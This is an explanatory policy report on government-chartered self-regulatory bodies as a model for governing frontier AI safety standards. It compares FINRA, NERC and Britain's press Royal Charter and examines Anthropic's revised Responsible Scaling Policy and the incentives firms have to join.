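# Government-chartered self-regulatory bodies and voluntary AI safety standards

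## What a chartered self-regulatory body is, and why it is proposed for AI

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that makes and enforces rules for the firms in its own industry. Some SROs rest only on an agreement among their members. Others hold a charter, which is a public act (a statute, royal charter, registration or licence) that recognises the body and sets the conditions it must meet. Governments have tried versions of chartered self-regulation for American stockbrokers, British newspapers and Indian digital publishers. Lawyers and policy researchers now propose it for artificial intelligence, where frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, largely follow safety standards that they wrote themselves and can rewrite. The question is how much structure a charter can give such standards.

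In self-regulation, strictly defined, an industry writes and applies its own rules without legal backing. In co-regulation, the industry writes or applies the rules and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them. A chartered self-regulatory organization (SRO) is therefore a form of co-regulation, despite its name.

European law has drawn the line between self-regulation and co-regulation in different places. Under the agreement summarised in the European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003), co-regulation meant that the legislature set objectives in a legislative act and entrusted recognised parties, such as firms or associations, with achieving them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), on audiovisual media, requires less: at minimum, a "legal link" between self-regulation and the national legislator, with public authorities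 recognising the scheme, auditing its processes and able to intervene if it misses its aims. The 2003 agreement also ruled out both methods where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake. Opponents of private rule-making for AI could reasonably raise the same objection, since how much catastrophic risk a society accepts is not merely a technical question.

### The three tiers

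The arrangement has three levels. Firms, at the bottom, follow an industry code, which is a set of written commitments that the industry drafts, alone or with others. A private body, in the middle, turns the code into rules, checks its members against them and punishes breaches. The supervisor, at the top, is a public authority that approves the body's rules, hears appeals and can withdraw recognition. The term "registration" causes some confusion because a supervisor may register either the body or the code itself. A code that is registered gains legal effect and is called a registered code.

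AI already has something like the middle tier in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that coordinates risk management among its members. In April 2026, every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it. Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the Forum lacks the statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight of a supervised SRO.

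### One rule, from draft to appeal

Thomas sketches a rule that such a body might adopt. A model that scores above a set threshold on a biological-weapons risk test must undergo further safety tests before release. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* sets out the next steps for existing SROs under American securities law, and it is a useful guide here because the AI proposals borrow from it.

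A committee of the body drafts the rule, perhaps with safety researchers on loan from the developers. The body files the draft with the supervisor, along with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The supervisor publishes it and takes comments from anyone interested. It then has 45 days, which it can extend by another 45, to approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings. Proceedings may last until 180 days after publication, or 240 with an extension. If the supervisor misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved.

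The supervisor must approve any rule that is consistent with the statute, even if it would prefer different wording. If it wants a stricter rule, it can amend the body's rules itself after public notice and a hearing, and the new text then counts as the body's own. Interpretations of existing rules, administrative changes and fees take effect on filing, and the supervisor has 60 days to suspend them. Including fees is odd, because it lets a body raise its charges before the supervisor has approved the increase. Thomas would treat updates to test benchmarks the same way as these filings.

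Suppose a developer finishes a model that scores above the threshold. The developer submits the extra test results, but the body finds them inadequate and demands better safeguards or blocks the release. If the developer releases the model anyway, the body suspends and fines the developer. The developer can appeal within the body, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court. The penalty stays in force during an appeal to the supervisor unless the supervisor pauses it. The supervisor can uphold the penalty, or reduce or cancel it if it is excessive or burdens competition more than the purposes of the law require. A firm that the body refuses to admit can also appeal, and the supervisor can order the body to admit it.

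The body might also see the breach and do nothing. Under the U.S. Code, the supervisor can then censure the body, limit its activities, suspend its registration for up to twelve months or revoke it. Thomas would also let the supervisor sue the developer directly. That seems wise, because revoking the registration of an industry's only SRO leaves nobody to apply the rules, and a supervisor will hesitate to create a gap that it would then have to fix.

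### What "voluntary" can mean

"Voluntary" can mean three things when applied to a safety standard. It can mean that firms choose whether to join the self-regulatory body, that members choose whether to follow the standard, or that firms are exempt from any law on the same subject.

Arrangements differ in how many of these freedoms they leave developers. Thomas would leave the largest developers none, because Congress would compel them to join and the body's rules would carry the force of federal law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would let developers choose whether to join. A developer that submitted to a government-authorised private body and met its standard of care would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse its models. This is a safe harbour, a legal protection that a firm earns by following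 an approved code or holding a certificate. A developer that stayed out would break no rule, but it would not have this protection in court. A company's own safety policy leaves the firm the most freedom, because there is no body to join and the company can change the text.

Wherever joining is a choice, a firm will join when

L + M + R + A > D + C + F

The left side shows the value to the firm of legal protection (L), market access (M), reputation (R) and avoided regulation (A). The right side shows dues (D), compliance costs (C) and lost freedom (F), meaning the products and release dates that the firm can no longer decide alone. Nobody can put reliable figures on most of these, but the inequality helps explain why some schemes attract many members and others attract none.

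Avoided regulation is the least dependable item on the left. It has value only if the firm believes that regulation is coming, so the European Union counted a legislative backstop as an important factor in getting firms to comply with codes. And if a legislature holds off because the industry as a whole looks orderly, firms that never joined benefit as much as members do. A government can, however, reserve legal protection and market access for members. At the extreme, it can close the market to everyone else, as the United States does for stockbrokers through their regulator, FINRA. M is then the firm's entire business, and the right-hand side hardly matters.

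### Why company policies look too weak

The strongest recent evidence against relying on company policies comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed in that version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In October 2024, it restated this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

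On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier obligation to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong safety case, for as long as it believes its lead is significant. It will also hold back if all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. It promises no delay if rivals are close behind and less careful, which is the case that worries people most. In April, according to its list of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free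 to pause whenever it thinks fit, though this does not oblige it to pause as the earlier text did.

Anthropic's main argument is about collective action. If one developer stops while others go on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Thomas slightly overstates the pressure in concluding that competition left the company no choice, because Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The company gave up the pledge in anticipation, before the pledge had required it to pause. This makes such pledges harder to rely on than if competition had forced the change.

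Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic's (2026) announcement gave three reasons for the change: ambiguous evidence about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, an anti-regulatory political climate, and safeguards at the higher levels that no company could achieve alone. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological risk, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials did not finish before stronger models were released.

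A chartered body would help with some of these problems more than others. It would spread the burden of caution across rivals, which directly addresses the collective action problem. It could settle who decides in ambiguous cases, but that would not give it a better test. Security measures against the most capable states would need help from national security agencies under any arrangement.

The older policy did have some effect. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build filters against weapons-related requests, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic is judging its own work here, though GovAI agrees that such frameworks became a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many close observers think Anthropic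 broke its commitments by revising the policy, and that some now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless. A more defensible reading is that a company policy can raise standards when following it is a moderate burden, but outsiders should not count on it when following it would mean the company losing its lead.

Anthropic prefers an arrangement close to a chartered self-regulatory body. It writes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that third parties should probably govern all relevant frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate, with standards bodies and auditors doing some of this through voluntary mechanisms in the meantime.

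### Why a private body, and the worry about capture

The usual reasons for making the third party private are expertise, pay and speed. The people who understand a frontier model's training and safety tests mostly work for the company that built it, and much of what they know is confidential or was never written down. Thomas would bring them into rule-making by secondment and use industry fees to pay permanent staff market wages, free of government salary limits and yearly appropriations. Ball points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. It remains short of money and runs on outdated computer systems despite support from both parties. He also concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes have by most accounts hired well, which weakens the argument about pay.

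Ball also cites trust as a reason. Developers that share safety information directly with one another risk an antitrust investigation, and they may fear that a government regulator would use what it learned against them. A neutral private body could act as an intermediary.

An SRO would certainly make rules faster than Congress, but it is less clear whether it would keep up with AI. A contested rule could take 240 days under the securities timetable, whereas Anthropic revised its policy three times in the three months after February 2026. Much would depend on how many changes could go through the fast track, where the supervisor sees each change only after it has taken effect.

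The standard worry is capture, meaning control of a regulator, public or private, by the firms it is meant to regulate. Ball observes that this can happen without corruption. When the subject is highly technical and the firms know far more than the regulator, the regulator comes to defer to them through ordinary contact. He makes this argument against a central government agency, but it applies at least as strongly to a body that the firms fund and partly staff. Thomas accepts the danger and notes that an AI body might have only a dozen members, each with great political influence. He proposes independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and a supervisor willing to intervene as safeguards.

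The argument for a private body assumes that government lacks the expertise to write the rules. Without that expertise, even a willing supervisor will have trouble recognising a bad rule when the industry submits one. Thomas replies that every form of regulation, including the present one, is open to industry influence, and that an SRO would at least move that influence from private lobbying into a public procedure. This is a fair point about openness, but it does not show that the public side would win many arguments.

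Past schemes offer some evidence, and the same questions apply to each. Who joined, and did the law require them to? Who wrote the rules, and could the supervisor change them? Who funded the scheme? A body that depends on its members' dues has reason to please the largest of them. Who could punish members, and did they ever do so? What happened to small firms, for whom dues and compliance can cost more than membership is worth?

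## The American brokers' regulator FINRA

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private, not-for-profit company that regulates brokers in the United States. It writes rules for its member firms, inspects them, fines them and can expel them. Expulsion puts most firms out of business. The members fund FINRA, and they number more than 3,200 according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. Americans who want a chartered regulator for AI usually point to FINRA as a model, though it took decades to reach its present form and is now trying to change again.

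### How membership became compulsory

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves and gave the SEC powers to hold in reserve. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said that government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", according to an August 2026 Cato Institute essay. Congress's reasons were partly practical. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* quotes John Dickinson, an assistant secretary of commerce, who conceded that exchanges might not police themselves very diligently. He thought the ineffectiveness of direct government regulation on that scale would be a bigger problem than lax self-policing.

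The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. It added section 15A to the Securities Exchange Act, which lets an association of brokers register with the SEC if it shows that it can enforce both its own rules and the securities laws. The association's rules must give members fair representation in choosing directors, allocate dues equitably and provide a fair disciplinary procedure. FINRA's charter is this registration, which the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) obtained in 1939. In 2007, NASD combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

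Joining NASD was at first voluntary, but the law let NASD forbid its members to give outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another. Non-members therefore paid the same prices as the public. Some brokers stayed out anyway, and from the 1960s the SEC had to regulate them itself. Congress ended this in 1983 by requiring most brokers to join. Commercial advantage had brought in much of the industry but not all of it, which is a problem for any voluntary scheme in which the firms most likely to stay out are also the least careful.

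Congress also tightened supervision in 1975, after experience had exposed gaps in how the private bodies performed. It gave the SEC more power to review their rules and penalties, change those rules and enforce the law directly. The Cato Institute calls this the federalisation of self-regulation. Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, reached a similar view in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, subtitled "Not Self-Regulation after All". *Between Contract and Command*, a law review article, puts more weight on the contract between FINRA and its members as a source of FINRA's authority, though a broker that refuses to sign it can hardly do business with the public.

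### From a draft to a binding rule

FINRA's staff draft a rule and its board votes on it. According to FINRA's *Board of Governors December Meeting* (2025), the board approved a proposal that month to let firms send customers information electronically by default, while customers could still choose paper. FINRA then files the rule with the SEC for comment and approval, which can take months even when the subject is narrow. On 22 January 2026, FINRA filed a change to its corporate financing rules, and the SEC (2026) issued its release on the filing on 23 April.

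FINRA can introduce fees faster because they take effect on filing. In spring 2026 it set charges for brokers to help pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in American markets. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026) is dated 15 May, two weeks after the start of the period the charges cover.

The SEC rarely uses its power to rewrite FINRA's rules, according to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). The Cato Institute says the SEC has also used informal pressure to shape what self-regulatory bodies do. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling how much of FINRA's rulebook reflects its own judgement rather than informal pressure from the SEC.

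A supervisor can go further and take back a job it has delegated. FINRA and the exchanges, 29 private bodies in all, jointly own and run the audit trail. The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that on 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take control of it and pay for it with money from Congress. The SEC concluded that dividing control among so many owners had made the system hard to run, and its chairman said operating costs had grown to nearly $250 million a year before recent cuts. For this system at least, the SEC has come to prefer yearly appropriations to industry money, which supporters of a private AI regulator usually argue is the steadier source.

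### A disciplinary case

A case often starts when FINRA staff examine a firm by inspecting its records and questioning its people. A customer complaint or odd trading data can also start a case. If the staff find a likely breach, enforcement lawyers investigate. Most firms settle at this point. If a firm contests the charges, a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry hears the evidence and decides the case.

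The losing side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, which has industry and non-industry members. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2025) lists three people appointed to the council by the board for four-year terms, including a law professor and someone from a trading venue. A firm that loses there can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court. Since a 2024 court ruling, FINRA can no longer use its fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the merits.

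Washington (2025), in *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication*, observes that scholars have documented the internal courts of federal agencies fairly well but understand less about the link between agencies and the private courts of SROs. In response to the concern that a body might fine its members to pay its bills, FINRA (2026) says it accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts how it may spend them.

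### Who sits on the board

The board has 22 seats, according to FINRA. A firm's size depends on its number of "registered persons", the staff registered with FINRA to do securities business.

| Seat | Number | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms (1 to 150 registered persons) | 3 | Small firms elect |
| Mid-size firms (151 to 499) | 1 | Mid-size firms elect |
| Large firms (500 or more) | 3 | Large firms elect |
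| Exchange-floor member, independent dealer or insurance affiliate, investment company affiliate | 3 | Board appoints |
| Public governors | 11 | Board appoints |
| FINRA's chief executive | 1 | Seat comes with the job |

A public governor must have no material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory organization. The rule covers present ties, so people who used to work in the industry can qualify. The current public governors include a former finance chief of the brokerage Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, and two former directors of the SEC division that oversees trading. The board appoints public governors from candidates proposed by its own nominating committee, and neither the SEC nor any other public body chooses them.

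The public governors' majority is also thin. In September 2024 FINRA had 12 public governors and 10 from industry. It now has 11 and 10, so the board would tie if the chief executive sided with industry.

On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to approve a board of 13 to 20 members on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, reversing the current public majority, according to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement Action* (2026), a post on the blog Bureaucracy Times. The proposal would also allow industry majorities on the nominations and regulatory policy committees, keep the public majority on the audit committee, and let governors serve nine years in a row instead of six.

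The present arrangement began as a remedy for regulatory capture. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD, which then owned the Nasdaq stock market, had failed to oversee it properly, and that the dealers who set prices there had gained undue influence over NASD's regulatory work. The SEC ordered NASD to carry out 14 undertakings, one of which required substantial public and non-industry representation in its governance.

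FINRA now argues that the reason no longer applies, because NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006. It also says that a smaller board with more industry expertise would work better, and that professional staff make enforcement decisions. These are reasonable points about the old conflict of interest, but there is a more basic conflict, in which brokers help govern the body that disciplines brokers, and it does not depend on who owns Nasdaq. According to Bureaucracy Times, FINRA also says that its members are not involved in adjudication, which is hard to reconcile with the industry seats on the appeals council. FINRA may mean only that its board and members stay out of individual decisions.

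### The record

In 2015, FINRA imposed $95.1 million in fines and ordered more than $96 million in restitution to customers. It regulated nearly 4,000 firms and about 640,000 brokers at the time. These totals show that FINRA punishes its members, but they are a poor measure of how well it regulates. Fines could be low because a regulator ignores violations or because firms follow the rules.

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a fraud that the press put at $50 billion when it collapsed in 2008. Irwin (2012), in *Self-Regulation of the Retail Securities Markets*, faults both the SEC and FINRA over it. FINRA's defence was that it had no jurisdiction over the investment advisory business through which Madoff ran the fraud. That is partly an excuse, since FINRA regulated the brokerage in the same firm, but it also points to a weakness of any membership body, which has no powers beyond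 what its charter covers. The case is weaker evidence against private regulators as such, because the SEC, a public agency with wider powers, missed the fraud too.

Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, raises a bigger objection. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts that SROs could be part of AI regulation but not the whole of it. He worries about a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. Financial crises are a fair test, and FINRA's supporters tend to avoid it. FINRA exists to protect investors and keep markets honest, as Smith (2026), its head of complex investigations, told a House hearing in April. It is not responsible for preventing banking collapses. *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, a law review article, proposes a new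 form of self-regulation aimed directly at systemic risk, but concedes that the financial industry lacks the incentives for it. FINRA's long experience with dishonest brokers is therefore limited evidence about catastrophic risk, the subject of most AI proposals.

Several changes under way in 2026 would favour the firms. An outside review recommended changes to FINRA's enforcement process, and FINRA appears open to them. Experts told Law360, in *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*, that these could give firms more transparency and easier credit for cooperating. The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA 2026), whose members represent investors against brokers, argued that separate proposals on arbitration would reduce investors' access to justice and allow more dismissals before a hearing. Its members have a financial interest in more cases going ahead, and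 procedures that are better for firms may also be fairer. Still, these changes and the board proposal all tend to favour firms, and much now depends on how closely the SEC examines them.

### Why an SRO goes easy on its members

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, offer an economic explanation for weak enforcement that does not depend on corruption. They model only the enforcement of rules against cheating customers. The SRO chooses how often to investigate its members and what penalties to impose, and members then compete for customers, who know the enforcement policy. Because the SRO maximises its members' welfare, it investigates less often than customers would like.

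A simplified version with invented figures shows why. Suppose a broker can steal $100 from a customer without the customer noticing. The SRO investigates with probability p, and an investigation always finds the theft. A broker who is caught loses both the $100 and the fee for the job, w. Honesty pays if

w ≥ (1 − p)(w + 100), which means w ≥ 100(1 − p)/p

To keep the broker honest, the fee must be at least $100 if the SRO investigates half of all jobs, and at least $300 if it investigates a quarter. A rival cannot win the customer by charging less, because the customer can work out that a broker on a lower fee would do better by stealing. Lax enforcement thus acts as a price floor, and honest brokers profit from it as much as any others.

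Customers would choose a different investigation rate from the SRO. Suppose an investigation costs $400 and customers bear the cost. Their total bill is lowest when the SRO investigates half of all jobs, at $100 for the broker plus an average of $200 for investigations. Left alone, the SRO would keep lowering the rate as long as customers would still pay the brokers' higher fees.

If the government can also investigate, each investigation costs it $625 because it knows the industry less well. On these figures, a little more investigation is worth that price to customers whenever the rate is below 40 per cent, so the government would step in below that point. The SRO does best to raise its own rate to 40 per cent, which it can do more cheaply, and the government never has to act. The customer's bill comes to $310, close to the ideal $300. The paper's second result is that the threat of government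 enforcement makes the SRO stricter, by just enough to keep the government out. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports an experiment that bore out these predictions, including that even an inefficient government can offset most of the members' market power.

However, the threat of government intervention weakens if the government is too inefficient. If a government investigation cost $10,000, the threat would start to work only below a rate of 10 per cent, and the broker's fee would be $900. This is a problem for AI, where the main argument for a private body is that government lacks the expertise to do the work itself. That lack of expertise makes a private regulator look more attractive, but it also gives the regulator less reason to be strict.

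The government's willingness to intervene matters as much as its ability. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), argues that firms in other industries regulate themselves partly because they fear something more onerous. It goes too far in also arguing that the American government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly in AI. Thomas describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model in 2026, before negotiations ended the restriction. But self-regulation needs a government that responds predictably when enforcement gets lax, and an improvised intervention that ends in informal talks gives an SRO little idea of how strict it has to be.

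Other assumptions would fail with a handful of AI developers:

- The people at risk are customers, who can walk away or change what they pay. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would also hit people who never bought anything from its developer, so the market would put less of a limit on laxity.
- An investigation always reveals the truth. Safety tests for frontier models often do not, as Anthropic found with its tests for biological risk.
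- The members are alike and compete on equal terms. A few large developers would each want different rules. Thomas thinks this helps, since some firm will always gain from seeing its rivals investigated, but the same firms could also agree to leave one another alone.
- The SRO must choose whom to investigate. With a dozen members it could examine all of them all the time. Laxity would then show up in the standard a model has to meet, which is harder for outsiders to notice than a falling number of inspections.

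Having few firms might even help in one respect. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to review one another's plants, because one firm's disaster would ruin public confidence in all of them. The Los Angeles Times piece credits the institute with making the industry safer, though its author sits on the institute's advisory board. AI developers may come to share that fear, which brokers mostly lack because customers of one firm seldom leave the market when another firm cheats.

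Investigations can also displace other kinds of discipline. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, a later paper by DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), models a market where customers can punish bad behaviour by taking their business elsewhere. The threat of SRO investigations can crowd out these reputational penalties, which benefits members and leaves customers worse off. An AI body could do similar harm if buyers took its approval as a reason to stop asking their own questions.

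### The grid regulator NERC

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid, has the same basic design as FINRA but differs in its membership rules and its supervisor's powers. Power companies followed its standards voluntarily until Congress provided for mandatory ones in 2005, two years after a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The standards now bind the owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid whether or not they belong to NERC, so the law does not need to make anyone join. The supervisor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a specific matter. Unlike the SEC, it cannot rewrite the text, and Thomas notes that it cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. It can penalise power companies directly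 for breaking a standard, but this does not help much if the standard is too weak. NERC also has a committee of industry technical experts that can report new risks directly to its board, and Thomas would create a similar one for the safety staff of AI developers.

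## The British Royal Charter for press self-regulators

American brokers must join FINRA to do business, but Britain's Royal Charter for press self-regulators doesn't require publishers to join a regulator. They can set one up, join one or ignore the system. A public body, the Press Recognition Panel, certifies any regulator that applies and meets its conditions. The system is therefore the closest available test of a charter over a body that nobody has to join. The Panel has approved only one regulator, Impress, whose members are mostly small publishers. Most national newspapers belong to a rival, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which has never applied for certification.

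### From the Leveson Inquiry to the Charter

In July 2011, after journalists hacked into people's phone messages, the British government set up an inquiry into press standards under a senior judge, Lord Justice Leveson. His report came out in November 2012. The industry's complaints body, the Press Complaints Commission, had answered to no outside supervisor. Inforrm (2013), a media law blog sympathetic to reform, summarised Leveson's view of the commission as "the creature of the industry".

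Leveson wanted every significant news publisher to join an independent regulator that the publishers would set up themselves. A separate recognition body would check that the regulator was independent and effective, but would not regulate the press. No law would force publishers to join. The UK government's *Information note on draft Royal Charter* (2013) explained that pressure to join would come from the courts, which could rely on recognition when dealing with litigation against the press.

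Leveson recommended that a statute give the recognition body its authority. Ministers instead chose a royal charter, which the monarch grants, to calm newspapers' fears about a press law. The Media Standards Trust (2013), a reform group, preferred a statute but welcomed the charter once the political parties agreed on it.

Publishers were not reassured and submitted a rival charter through their industry body. A government committee rejected it in October 2013 because, Inforrm reported, it fell short on independence and access to arbitration. The Privy Council, which handles royal charters, lists 30 October 2013 as the date the official Charter was granted. The Panel was established on 3 November 2014, according to Inforrm.

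### What the Panel checks

The day before the Charter was approved, Burrell annotated its final draft for *The Independent* in *Press regulation*. The Panel's board has a chair and four to eight other members. Current and former editors, anyone who publishes news, members of Parliament and ministers cannot sit on it.

The Panel has much less power than the SEC has over FINRA. It can grant recognition, review it after two years and every three years after that, and withdraw it with three months' notice. The Panel must recognise any regulator that meets the criteria, and the Charter gives it no power to rewrite a regulator's rules or punish a publisher. These limits protect the press from the state, but they also leave the Panel with no power over a regulator that never applies.

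The charter sets 29 criteria, and the ones on appointments are strict. An appointment panel nominates the regulator's board. A substantial majority of the panel must be independent of the press, and at most one member can be a serving editor. Most of the board must also be independent of the press, and no serving editor can sit on it. By contrast, FINRA's member firms elect several of its governors.

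The industry and the regulator's board must agree a funding settlement that covers four or five years, well before the old one runs out. This gives publishers fewer chances to threaten the budget when they dislike a decision. The Charter does not treat industry money as improper influence in itself.

Small publishers get access mainly through the last criterion, which requires a regulator to open membership to all publishers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The regulator may offer different terms to different types of publisher. The Press Recognition Panel's *Cyclical review of the recognition of IMPRESS under the Royal Charter* (2025) adds that the terms must take account of a publisher's finances.

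Arbitration is probably the most expensive duty for a small publisher. A recognised regulator must offer people with legal claims a private alternative to court, free apart from a small administration fee. Local newspapers feared they would face a large number of claims. Ponsford (2013) reported in *Government gives ground on arbitration and Editors' Code* that the government made concessions in October 2013. The Panel can now let local and regional publishers opt out if arbitration causes them serious financial harm.

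The regulator must also be able to order corrections and fine a publisher up to 1 per cent of the publication's turnover, capped at £1 million. It cannot stop anyone from publishing anything.

### The inducements in the Crime and Courts Act

Parliament put the incentives to join in a separate law, the *Crime and Courts Act 2013*. Sections 34 to 38 deal with exemplary damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the claimant. A court normally cannot award them against a publisher that belonged to an approved regulator, unless the regulator's decision about a penalty was manifestly irrational. A court can award them against a publisher outside the system, but only if the publisher showed an outrageous, deliberate or reckless disregard for the claimant's rights and other remedies could not adequately punish it. When deciding whether to award them, the court must consider why the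 publisher had not joined.

Section 39 limits aggravated damages to compensation for mental distress. It applies equally to members and non-members, so it gives nobody a reason to join. These sections came into force on 3 November 2015 and remain law.

A careful newspaper might expect never to face exemplary damages, but section 40 would have mattered far more often because it dealt with who pays the legal costs in claims for libel, breach of privacy and similar wrongs.

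Suppose someone sues a newspaper for libel, each side spends £200,000 on lawyers, and an approved regulator's arbitration scheme could have settled the dispute. English courts normally make the loser pay the winner's costs. For simplicity, assume the loser pays all of them. The newspaper's legal bill, before any damages, would be as follows.

| Result | Ordinary rule | Member under section 40 | Non-member under section 40 |
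|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper loses | £400,000 | £200,000 | £400,000 |
| Newspaper wins | Nothing | Nothing | £400,000 |

If the member loses, the claimant still has to pay their own lawyers, because the claimant could have used arbitration instead. If the member wins, the ordinary rule applies and the claimant pays for both sides. A non-member pays for both sides whatever the result.

A non-member is therefore worse off than under the ordinary rule only if it wins, including when its story was true. A claimant with a weak case would have had little to lose by suing a non-member, and the newspaper would have had good reason to settle.

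If a newspaper wins a fraction q of such claims, membership saves it an average of

£200,000 × (1 + q)

per claim. A newspaper that fought ten of them a year and won half would save £3 million a year. In the joining condition set out earlier, that is a very large value for legal protection.

As enacted, the *Crime and Courts Act 2013* let a court depart from these rules if arbitration could not have resolved the issues, or if a different order was "just and equitable in all the circumstances". Judges who disliked making a winning newspaper pay might have used the second exception often, but no case ever settled how broad it was.

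The section also could not apply until the Panel had approved a regulator, but one approval was enough, however few publishers had joined that regulator. Newspapers with no intention of joining Impress therefore had a strong interest in whether the Panel recognised it.

### Recognition, a rival and repeal

The Panel recognised Impress on 25 October 2016. The News Media Association, which represents newspaper publishers, asked the High Court to quash the decision, arguing that the Panel had misinterpreted and misapplied the Charter (*NMA Impress judgment*, 2017). The challenge failed (The Drum, 2019).

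Ministers still had to bring section 40 into force, and none ever did. The Conservative Party had promised since 2017 to repeal it, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *Annual Recognition Report* (2025). Parliament repealed it through the Media Act 2024, with effect from 24 July that year. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) reported that the Labour government, which took office that month, had no plans to bring it back.

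The Charter's drafters protected it by requiring a two-thirds majority of those voting in each House of Parliament to change it. But section 40 was part of an ordinary statute, so an ordinary majority could remove the main reason to join while leaving the Charter and the Panel intact.

In figures published by Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, Impress counted 121 publishers with just over 200 titles among its own members, and 94 publishers with more than 1,500 titles in IPSO. In September 2024, Press Gazette reported that every national newspaper belonged to IPSO except *The Guardian*, *The Observer*, the *Financial Times* and *The Independent*, which belonged to neither regulator. Thousands of other publishers belonged to neither, according to an earlier count in Legal Futures' *Press panel pleads with government to introduce legal costs incentive*.

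### Why the large publishers stayed out

Publishers objected mostly to the state's involvement, fearing that a future Parliament would use the Charter to tighten control of the press. In its legal analysis, *Draft Royal Charter on Self-Regulation of the Press*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objected that the draft fixed the regulator's structure in too much detail. Index on Censorship, a campaign group and magazine publisher, refused to join any regulator that needed approval from a body created by the state, even though it thought section 40 could leave it with crippling costs. Its willingness to take that risk is good evidence that the objection was sincere.

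The evidence for the big newspaper groups is weaker, because they had asked for a royal charter themselves. Burrell notes that their version would have allowed changes only with unanimous support from its recognition panel, the regulator's board and the boards of the publishers' trade associations. It would also have given serving editors a majority on the committee that writes the press code. The industry could evidently accept a charter if it held a veto, so control seems to have mattered to it at least as much as keeping the state out.

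The Panel blames the low uptake on the fact that section 40 was never brought into force, and argued for years that it would lead publishers to join or form an approved regulator. Now that the section has been repealed, this can't be tested. The exemplary damages rules did come into force and brought in no national newspaper, but they covered too few cases to tell us much about section 40. IPSO's *Annual Report 2024* welcomed the repeal as the end of an important legal uncertainty, so the industry had evidently taken the threat seriously, though not seriously enough to join. Any minister who brought the section into force would have had to face the newspapers it penalised. Large publishers in effect bet that no minister would do so, and none did.

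The remaining explanation is that IPSO asked less of its members. The Panel's 2025 annual report called it "the more forgiving regime". Its fees start higher, at about £200 a year compared with £50 plus tax at Impress. A separate organisation, the Regulatory Funding Company, sets and collects IPSO's fees. They depend on readership and turnover, according to IPSO's *Who can join?*, so a national newspaper presumably pays far more than the minimum. For a large group, even that is likely to matter less than how strictly the regulator treats complaints.

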